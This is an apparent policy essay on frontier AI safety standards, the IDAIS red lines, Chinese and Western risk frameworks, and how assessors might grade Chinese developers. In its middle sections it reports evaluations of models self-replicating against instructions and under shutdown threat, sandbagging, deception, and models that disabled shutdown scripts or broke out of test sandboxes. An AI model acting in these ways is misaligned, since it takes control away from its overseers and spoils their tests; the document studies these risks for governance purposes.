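Chinese standards bodies are moving faster. Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reports that the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, announced a working group on AI safety standards in March. By mid-May, the group's members were discussing 16 proposed national standards at a meeting attended by representatives of more than 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

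Much of the Chinese work concerns more immediate risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a planned benchmark covering 31 risks in areas such as content safety, fairness and privacy. The Internet Society of China's industry guideline on compliance for general-purpose models, *人工智能通用大模型合规管理体系 指南* (2025), covers official registration, content safety and data handling. A company could follow both without finding out whether its model helps people make weapons.

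Other Chinese projects come closer to addressing loss of control. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* discusses a report that proposes eight standards for the security of AI agents, six of them for the next year or two. The report focuses on problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but its measures include limits on agents' autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system. China Briefing describes a separate draft that sorts AI applications into five security levels, the highest being "extraordinarily major". A threshold for biological weapons would instead have to apply to the model itself, before anyone builds an application on it.

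The most direct attempt is an American project at INCITS, a standards developer that ANSI accredits. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to join. The planned framework would apply only to the most advanced general-purpose models and cover the whole process of managing their distinctive risks, including advanced cyber and biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum supports it.

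Such a framework could fill the gap that company B exploited if it required tests for dangerous capabilities, set the test result at which a developer must stop, and required stronger evidence before weights are released. ANSI did not promise any of these in its announcement. The project could later go to ISO and IEC, where Chinese experts could amend it. If American companies had settled the thresholds by then, Chinese developers might regard the international standard as Western leading practice.

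## Red lines proposed jointly by Chinese and Western scientists

A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 still decides for itself which risks are acceptable. A red line removes that choice for a few outcomes by prohibiting a behaviour or use of AI altogether. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which ban these weapons outright instead of managing their risks. The frontier AI red lines with the best claim to joint Chinese and Western authorship come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists.

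### The dialogues and their signatories

Four computer scientists started the dialogues in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises them. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

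Most signatories are academics, but a few have closer ties to companies and governments. According to Concordia AI, the Shanghai signatories included former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo, and xAI adviser Dan Hendrycks. In Beijing, the scientists also presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including 01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee. The officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

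### From Ditchley to London

IDAIS describes its first statement, from a meeting at Ditchley Park near Oxford, as a call for global action on AI safety. The second, from Beijing in March 2024, contains the red lines. They cover autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, cyberattacks, deception, and help with weapons of mass destruction. The signatories called the list "non-exhaustive" and proposed it as a way for countries to coordinate.

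In Venice that September, the scientists considered how to verify that developers were respecting the red lines. Their statement, reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says that frontier developers must demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the *Edwards* case put it on the mine owner. The scientists also proposed emergency preparedness agreements, under which national safety authorities would commit to measures such as registering models. An international body could later set verification standards, and countries could make access to their markets conditional on compliance.

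The Shanghai statement of July 2025 called for safety assurances from developers, verifiable global red lines for AI behaviour, and investment in systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, while this one said some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

The latest statement came from a three-day meeting at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text in Chinese and English. The statement focuses on cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors. The signatories predict that these actors, even with minimal resources, will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to prevent this.

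They also ask for more specific measures than before. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for hacking ability that trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. The scientists want a "legal compact" to lay these down, because voluntary commitments alone are not enough. For biology, they want graded oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with authorities testing potentially dangerous systems early. The statement does not set the thresholds.

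### Yellow lines as early warnings

Developers need to act before a model crosses a red line, especially if they publish its weights. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) therefore proposed a "yellow line", a lower level of ability that serves as an early warning. Models below the yellow line would need only basic tests, and models above it would need more rigorous checks.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI built their July 2025 framework around this idea. They place the lines by considering where a model runs, who or what might cause harm with it, and what it can do. The lines divide models into three zones. A green model can go into routine use with monitoring, and a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is red, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until the risk is reduced.

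Shanghai AI Lab applied the lines to 18 American, Chinese and French models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model reached a red zone.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
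| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models |

The entry for biology and chemistry is the least reassuring. The tests measured hazardous knowledge and the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures, and the researchers said they would need detailed threat modelling before drawing stronger conclusions. A result of "not ruled out" calls for caution under a framework like Anthropic's. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in such a case.

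The cyber results also show why an assessor should not assume that Chinese models are less dangerous because they trail in general ability. DeepSeek's R1, whose weights were already public, solved 25% of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, more than any American model in the study.

### How close 2026 models come to the Beijing lines

The first red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* applies this to exact copies and to new systems of similar or greater ability. A model that started its own training run overnight would cross this line, but a model that writes training code for a company's engineers to review does not.

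Several 2025 models could launch copies of themselves in a test environment. Self-improvement is harder to test. In an updated edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn from their own past work and build their own tools. Most of the models they tested picked up unsafe shortcuts, and reminders to be safe gave only superficial protection. But these agents changed their notes and tools, not the underlying model, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a model could build a stronger successor.

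The red line on power seeking, that no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence", is the least precise. Almost any agent acquires some resources to do its job, and the statement does not define "unduly". Shanghai AI Lab has no separate test for power seeking. The closest evidence is how often a model launches more copies of itself than a task requires. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B did so in all ten trials, but badly configured ordinary software might do the same. The OpenAI model that got around its controls during the attack on Hugging Face is a more worrying example, though people could reasonably disagree about whether it was seeking power or just pursuing its task.

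Under the Beijing red line on weapons, a system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The direct test is an uplift trial like company A's, and the result depends on what the model is compared with. A model may help a beginner much more than a search engine does, yet add little to what an earlier model already offered. The London signatories report that in two years frontier systems have gone from well below experts with PhDs to above them at writing and troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and that advanced systems can modify and design increasingly sophisticated pathogens. Since the Beijing line concerns design, a model could cross it even if its user lacked the skill to make the weapon. Current models are therefore close to the line, but the newest Shanghai results do not help determine how close, because the 2026 update did not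 repeat the biology tests.

Some AI systems can probably already do what the red line on cyberattacks forbids. The line, as quoted by Silicon UK, rules out systems that can "autonomously execute cyber attacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Liu and colleagues tested this ability in 32 simulated environments. Some had a single vulnerable server, some mixed vulnerable and secure servers, some required a chain of break-ins, and three had a working firewall. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.335 out of 1, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.280. No model completed the full attack chain, which meant breaking into one network and using it to reach another. The firewall results are unclear because three models beat one of the three firewalls according to the paper's table, but none did according to its text.

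Those tests ended on 31 January 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, as Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. The London signatories wrote that some systems could now carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. The Beijing line forbids the ability whether or not anyone uses it, so some 2026 models probably cross the line as worded.

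In London, the scientists asked for tests, delays, identity checks and early access for people who defend computer systems, but did not ask developers to withdraw such models. This is sensible because defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws. For cyberattacks, then, the scientists now recommend managing a risk that their own red line had prohibited.

The fifth line says that a system must not be able to mislead its creators about how likely it is to cross the other four, since deception can invalidate the tests for those lines. Shanghai AI Lab tests whether models lie under pressure and whether they "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, in an evaluation. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its additional training data was bad. In 2025, the Shanghai signatories already thought that some systems could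 undermine their creators' control. An assessor should give less weight to a clean result on copying or hacking if the same model has been caught sandbagging, although a model that deceives well enough will pass the deception test too.

### Turning the replication line into a rule

Shanghai AI Lab defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, including its weights, code and operating environment, on other machines without human supervision. This definition is much easier to test than the Beijing wording, and the lab's work on self-replication provides most of what a usable rule needs.

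In the main experiment, a model ran as an online service on a group of servers. As requests piled up, it had to bring its response time back to a healthy level. It had a manual and the commands for managing the servers, but nobody told it to copy itself. A human engineer would probably also launch more copies, so a model that did this showed that it could copy itself but didn't clearly disobey anyone.

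The researchers then changed the instructions for four models. In one version, they told the model not to consume or interfere with any of the servers' resources. In another, they added that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed. The figures show how often each model launched at least one copy in ten trials.

| Model | Original task | Resources forbidden | Forbidden, with shutdown threat |
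|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B ran without their extended reasoning mode.)

Shanghai AI Lab describes Claude Sonnet 4 as stable and conservative because it never launched more copies than the task needed. The Beijing line leads to a different judgment because it depends on permission, not the number of copies. Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself every time, even though it had been told not to use the resources. The instructions conflicted, however, because the model could hardly restore the service without using any resources. The copies of closed models were also incomplete, because each one still sent its questions to the developer's servers. The weights never moved, and the developer could have cut off every copy at once.

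A rule based on this test might work as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Test:** Before release, and again after any major change to the model or its tools, the developer runs the forbidden version 100 times. It removes the conflict by giving the model a permitted way to finish, such as asking a person for help. It tests an open-weight model a second time after retraining it as an attacker might.
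2. **Yellow line:** The model launches at least one copy without permission.
3. **Red line:** In an isolated network, the model even once moves a working copy, weights included, to a machine it has no permission to use, and keeps it running without help.
4. **Response to yellow:** The developer offers the model only as a monitored service, without the power to launch servers, and keeps the weights private.
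5. **Response to red:** The developer halts the release, disconnects the model from its internal networks and informs its regulator. It resumes only after outside evaluators have repeated the test and found the problem solved.

The number of trials matters because a model that copies itself in one run out of ten still has a 35% chance of getting through ten runs without doing so (0.9¹⁰). With 100 runs, even a model that copies itself 3% of the time has only a 5% chance of a clean record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ten clean runs are therefore encouraging but would not satisfy the rule.

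The other three models would need a retest with the conflict removed. If they still made copies, they would be rated yellow. The developers of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 could respond by limiting what their services can do. Alibaba could not do this for Qwen3-32B, because anyone could already download its weights.

Liu and colleagues added a harder scenario in 2026, in which an automated process kept shutting down the model's service. To keep running, the model had to set up a separate copy elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of trials without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. The models were told to keep the service available, so this again shows ability more than disobedience. All the models in this test dated from 2025 or earlier, though other tests in the paper used newer ones. Anyone applying the rule to a current model would need to run the test again.

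### Lower thresholds for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.ai published a companion framework, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, in November 2026. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapt the yellow and red lines from a second version of the Shanghai framework for models that anyone can download. They argue that developers should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model by retraining it, rather than how it behaves on release. An open-weight model would then cross a threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one.

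A developer can fully release a green model, provided that even its "uncensored" variants pose an acceptable risk. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release, for example to vetted researchers first. If a model crosses a red line, its developer suspends the release. If a released model turns out to be red, the developer cannot withdraw it, and society has to rely on other defences.

This improves Z.ai's position, because it had no framework in June and its staff have now helped write one with criteria for stopping a release. The framework is guidance for developers in general, so an assessor should ask Z.ai whether it applies the zones to its own models, which zone GLM-5.3 fell into, and which test results supported that placement.

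Two features could weaken the lines in practice. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier, arguing that such models add little to what is already available. Chinese developers could use this argument for most of their models, even those that are dangerous in absolute terms. The framework also lets the threshold depend on how well a society can withstand harm, so the same ability may be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. Because downloaded weights reach every country at once, a developer that takes this provision seriously would have to set its threshold for the countries with the weakest defences rather than for its home market.

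### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, a broader coalition took up the idea at the United Nations General Assembly with the Global Call for AI Red Lines. In its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the coalition urged governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The call now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations as supporters, including the Beijing researcher Yi Zeng.

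The call has wider support than the IDAIS statements but is less focused. It lists engineered pandemics alongside disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. Governments are more likely to disagree about unemployment than about pandemics, so the breadth that attracts signatories may make a treaty harder to write. The shorter Beijing list is a better starting point for a baseline on catastrophic risk.

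Most of the follow-up has been further work on defining the red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) has chapters on seven areas, including loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI control of critical infrastructure. UN News (2026) reported that in July 2026 the UN secretary-general called for common approaches to testing and risk management and for human control of every life-and-death decision. Governments do not appear to have reached the agreement the campaign asked for, with less than a month left before its deadline.

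### Objections to red lines as a yardstick

The scientists have no authority over companies. A signature from StepFun's co-founder does not bind StepFun, and the Anthropic employees who backed the Global Call did not commit Anthropic, whereas Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments as a company. According to The Verge Today, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society acknowledged this limit at the launch and said the red lines would eventually need an independent global institution "with teeth".

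Even without that authority, the lines have had influence in China. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, called for international red lines at the Seoul summit, signed the Shanghai statement and then wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the World Internet Conference's assessment, cites both IDAIS and the Global Call. DeepSeek has not promised to respect the Beijing lines, but an assessor can point out to it that leading Chinese scientists helped write them and that Z.ai, a Chinese competitor, has helped turn similar lines into conditions for release.

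Another objection is that a ban on an outcome does not specify which safeguards a developer must adopt. A company could not tell from the red line on weapons whether to filter its training data, train the model to refuse, or run an uplift trial. The Coal Mines Act had the same form, but it made an exception for what was not reasonably practicable, which a red line does not. At the Global Call's launch, Russell drew the strict conclusion that developers can comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", where AGI means AI that matches people across most tasks.

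That answer works for a model nobody has built yet, but it helps less with models already in use, where someone has to decide what protection is enough. The London statement partly fills this gap by naming safeguards, such as filtering dangerous biology out of the training data of open-weight models and checking the identity of users of closed ones. Leading practice can fill more of it, because evidence from the best companies helps show whether a developer has done what it could to achieve the result the red line sets.

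Red lines are also hard to word, because lines precise enough to prevent disputes go out of date. Futurism found the Venice statement relatively vague about the risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes a similar complaint about phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which identify a real concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026), however, argues that lists of forbidden outputs can never be complete, because developers discover new dangers only after they occur. The Beijing lines avoid this problem by naming whole classes of harm, but the tests used to apply them do not, since a model could fail in all 32 of Liu and colleagues' environments and still find another way into a hospital's network.

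Governments could fix the red line and let experts update the tests in an annex. Tse and colleagues suggest a useful addition, that developers retest a model whenever they change its training data, design, tools or form of release. This arrangement would have coped with Mythos, which arrived about nine weeks after Shanghai AI Lab finished testing. But it would also give great power to whoever revises the annex, because a small change to a test could move the red line without any government agreeing to it.

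## Does leading practice impose Western values?

A red line prohibits an outcome but lets developers choose their safeguards. Assessors usually judge whether those safeguards are enough by comparing them with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, and many people in China reject that comparison.

In February 2026, shortly before several Chinese companies released new models, Chinese industry insiders said that the country's companies were reducing AI risks in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. They also had commercial reasons to object. Safety worries had held back Chinese models abroad, and more than ten countries, including the United States, Italy and India, had banned or restricted DeepSeek, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their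 Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*.

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, made a more political objection that May. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey of Chinese expert opinion, reports that she favoured exchanges with the United States on incident reports, red-teaming and model evaluation methods. But she wrote that China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) likewise says the Chinese government wants an equal role when countries set AI standards.

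The objection contains three separate claims: that the risks on the assessor's list are Western worries, that the methods for dealing with them depend on Western institutions, and that outsiders have no authority to judge Chinese companies. A company could be right about one and wrong about the others. If Z.ai has no public whistleblowing policy, it may have another way of hearing about problems from its staff, but that would not explain a missing test for whether its models help people make bioweapons.

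### What Chinese policy asks for instead

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the American think tank SCSP, Channing Lee (2026) argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the main Chinese debate is about control against speed. Lee's clearest evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use automated accounts and fake audio and video to sharpen social divisions, and that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slower development.

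The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet regulator, exercises much of this control. It oversees content rules, algorithm filings, security assessments and the labelling of synthetic media. The assessment before launch is stricter in one respect than California's SB 53, which doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. But Lee writes that Chinese developers usually worry less about a future capability threshold than about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which could put their business at risk.

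The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which widens the subject further. If a chatbot insulted a national leader, leaked its users' data and explained how to culture a pathogen, all three would be failures of *anquan*, though English speakers would probably call them content, security and safety problems respectively. Lee argues that this blurs the distinctions between frontier risk, public safety and regime security, and asks whose control Xi Jinping means when he calls for "human control" over AI.

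China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) likewise warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. The meaning of *anquan* also depends on where officials use it. In 2024, Party leaders called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in a passage on public safety. An expert told China Media Project that this was the first time such a high-level document had used the term to refer to public safety instead of safe content.

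An assessor therefore needs to check what kind of *anquan* a test measured. A model may have passed a Chinese security assessment without ever being tested on questions about pathogens. A model's refusal to discuss politics should not affect its developer's score, because it has no bearing on mass casualties or loss of control.

### Weapons and loss of control in China's own framework

The claim that catastrophic risks are a Western worry is the easiest to check, because China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes its own list of risks in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 issues the framework under the CAC's guidance and has released a new version every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first two versions, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the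 risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how their treatment of loss of control developed.

| Version | Weapons misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | AI could help malicious actors gain knowledge of nuclear and biochemical weapons | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | Extremists and terrorists could gain such knowledge; developers should keep sensitive weapons data out of training | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first; "circuit breakers" for extreme situations |
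| 3.0 (2026) | Recognises biological risks from AI | Some models have already resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities or broken out of tests |

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the weapons passage in version 2.0 as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern training inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. The remedy in version 2.0 is the same data filtering that the International AI Safety Report found effective against harmful retraining. An assessor who asks DeepSeek whether it removed such material is therefore applying Chinese guidance as much as Western practice. Version 2.0 lists Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgments, so those two companies have little basis for calling its warnings foreign.

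TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats loss of control as only a future scenario. Citing industry reports, it describes models that edited or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic risks. Lee reports that the latest framework also recognises biological risks.

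These warnings have not convinced everyone in China. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that talk of an AI doomsday feels remote and distinctly Western to many people there. On this view, officials in Beijing could stop a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. TC260's examples of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts cast doubt on that confidence. Officials also could not shut down copies of a Chinese open-weight model running on foreign machines.

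Chinese experts also did not simply import the concern from recent American debates. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has long thought about the safety of advanced AI and wrote an article on its prospects in 2015, eight years before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that the most pressing AI risks cross borders, and mentions the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors. A commentator in China Daily praised version 2.0 for moving closer to international norms.

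Version 3.0 is not mandatory, however, so it does not require companies to control the risks it recognises. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says it serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. Earlier versions did lead to firmer rules. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to implement it, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025.

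Those first standards reflect the government's priorities. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and labels help the government exercise that control. The warnings about weapons have not led to a comparable duty. The closest step on loss of control is a May 2026 set of guidelines for AI agents, described in The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision.

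### Scoring items that rest on shared interests

The claim that the methods are Western is stronger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades, but partly conceded this claim by acknowledging that some of its criteria, such as companies' self-governance and information sharing, carry less weight in Chinese business.

An assessor can sort the 37 indicators in the 2026 edition by who benefits when a company does well on them. Testing whether a model can help with bioweapons benefits everyone an epidemic could reach, and an epidemic is unlikely to stay where it starts. Measures that stop strangers from training away a model's refusals also benefit people across borders, as does monitoring for models that try to evade control. A government that prioritizes social order has as much reason to fear a pathogen as one that prioritizes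 individual rights.

Protecting model weights from theft also serves a shared interest, and TC260 lists stolen weights among the risks to computing facilities. But this interest is less fully shared, because while neither the Chinese nor the American government wants a terrorist group to steal a powerful model, each might be content for its own agencies to copy the other country's models. A Chinese developer could therefore agree that it must protect its weights and still reasonably refuse to describe its defences to an American assessor.

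Other items depend more on particular institutions. In the 2026 index, three of the four indicators on governance and accountability concern whistleblowing. Five of the ten indicators on information sharing reward voluntary commitments, including reporting under a scheme of the G7, which does not include China.

Governance and information sharing together account for a third of a company's overall grade, but they don't explain the low Chinese scores. Based on the letter grades published by the Future of Life Institute, the average of the other four domains would still be at least 2.2 for Anthropic and below 1.1 for Z.ai and Alibaba. The largest failures are in areas such as risk assessment, where China and the West share an interest.

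Leading practice on labelling includes Chinese practice, so an assessor who looked for the strongest safeguards only in San Francisco and London would miss some of it. The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with contributing to China's binding national standards on watermarks.

### Functional equivalents

British safety inspectors allow a company to depart from recognised good practice if its own method controls the risk at least as well. The same approach suits items that depend on particular institutions. The assessor works out what each item is for, then checks whether a Chinese arrangement achieves the same purpose.

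Public disclosure lets outsiders check a developer's claims. A confidential report to a regulator can do this too, without revealing details that might help an attacker. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a Chinese state media report, an expert describes three layers of checking under version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework: a company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators carry out spot checks.

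On paper, that is more outside scrutiny than most American developers accept, but the system is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told the same outlet that China still urgently needed routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails.

A confidential report would be an adequate substitute only if it covered catastrophic risks, which Chinese filings mostly do not. It would also have to help people outside China. A regulator in Beijing may know that an open-weight model is dangerous, but a hospital in Nairobi at risk of an attack cannot read the filing. The developer could publish a short summary of which tests it ran and what it did about the results, or the regulator could share this information with foreign counterparts. The second option resembles the mutual exchange Cai said she would support.

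Whistleblowing policies are meant to let employees report problems to someone who can act on them. A confidential line to a Chinese regulator could serve the same purpose if it protected employees from retaliation and reached officials with the technical knowledge to respond. Such policies are hardly an established custom in the West. By mid-2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after media reports revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses.

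There is little sign so far of a channel for employees to report to the government. According to Geopolitechs, version 2.0 of the framework calls for complaint channels, but mainly as a way to involve the public. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai and urged Alibaba and DeepSeek to set one up as well. An assessor should accept a channel to the government in place of a published whistleblowing policy, but should ask for evidence that an employee can use it.

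Independent civil-society review is the hardest of the three to replace, because the reviewers gain nothing from the success of the company or its government. China has capable evaluators, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both test models and belong to the coalition of institutes that represents China on AI safety, although Elmgren and colleagues note that the coalition has limited resources.

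These evaluators can be independent of DeepSeek but not of the state. According to Lee, the government wants adoption of AI agents and similar technology to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, so an institute that gives a leading Chinese model a failing grade may also be obstructing national policy. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) says the debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". If few people in China campaign against a company, that is therefore weak evidence that the company has satisfied the public.

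Open weights partly make up for this. Foreign researchers can download many Chinese models and test them without permission from the company or the state, which they cannot do with a closed American model. TC260 makes the related criticism that developers of closed models design the safeguards alone and leave outsiders few ways to audit them. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it also lets third-party evaluators publish their safety results without censorship, so a company based in Beijing can allow this kind of review.

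### Whether outsiders may judge

Cai objects mainly to rules that would bind China without its consent. An assessor in London can judge Alibaba but cannot order it to do anything. People who live near a chemical plant can judge its safety without any authority over its owner, and users of a downloadable model are in a similar position wherever they live.

Chinese officials also judge American models, and neither side needs the other's agreement or values to identify risks. In his September essay, Chen warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get around the institute's testing sandbox.

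The demand for an equal say still has merit. If only Americans and Europeans choose the items, they will probably overlook weaknesses they are used to. A list written jointly with Chinese experts might mark down closed models whose safeguards nobody outside the company can inspect. It might also give credit for a government check before launch, if it covered catastrophic risks.

### Different values or missing safeguards

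Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, gave a less flattering reason for the gaps. He said on a podcast that the drive to catch up with the United States had overshadowed safety work and that most computing power went to training models, tech360.tv reports. He was describing a lack of attention and hardware for safety, which has little to do with culture. One former employee cannot speak for a whole industry, but his account fits Lee's observation that companies concentrate on the political mistakes that could end their business.

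American companies also face competitive pressure, and several have weakened their promises to pause because of it. "Western values" would not be a convincing explanation for that. When a Chinese developer lacks a safeguard, an assessor should likewise ask whether it uses a different method or gives the safeguard a lower priority, rather than assume that values explain the difference.

The industry insiders are right that DeepSeek should not lose marks merely for staying out of a G7 scheme or lacking an American-style whistleblowing policy. But a developer should still lose marks for releasing a powerful model without testing whether it helps people make weapons, because China's TC260 also warns of that danger.

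DeepSeek reportedly runs frontier-risk tests without publishing the results, which is a harder case. The company could show the results to the CAC or Shanghai AI Laboratory, which could confirm which tests DeepSeek ran and how it responded to the results. An assessor should accept that confirmation in place of a public system card. If DeepSeek has shown the results to nobody, it falls short of Chinese expectations as well as Western ones, since the checks described for version 3.0 include third parties and regulators.

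## Does leading practice serve the language of an AI race?

An assessor could drop every criterion that depends on Western institutions and still publish a table with American companies at the top and Chinese ones near the bottom. Another objection to such a table is that American politicians and companies could cite it as a reason to beat China, and Chinese officials could then dismiss safety arguments as a weapon.

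### From a ranking to a race

Leading practice starts to serve the language of an AI race when someone averages companies' grades by country. In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the six American and European companies average 1.54 overall and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, although xAI and Mistral both scored below the Chinese average. A headline writer could turn those averages into a claim that Western AI is twice as safe.

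Readers may then treat the gap as evidence of recklessness. They can easily go from seeing no published tests to believing that Chinese companies do not test, then that the companies do not care, and finally that China as a whole is careless. The index did not establish even that the companies do not test.

A reckless rival makes three policies look more attractive: bans on Chinese models, limits on selling AI chips to China, and fewer rules at home so that the more careful country stays ahead. The ranking supports them to different degrees. If a model gives out weapons instructions, a government has good reason to keep it out of sensitive uses, whoever made it. Chip controls may slow a careless developer, but they also leave it less computing power for safety tests. The ranking does not support lighter rules at home, because they would make it easier for the leading companies to drop the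 safeguards that earned their grades.

Chinese officials may then interpret a request for safeguards as a request to stay behind. A Chinese company that publishes a poor result gives its critics evidence for a ban, so it has a reason to publish less. Publishing less lowers its next grade, and the gap with Western companies appears to widen.

### Race talk is older than the rankings

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. The abstract gives corner-cutting as an example of such risks. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce talent and China announcing its aim to lead the world in AI.

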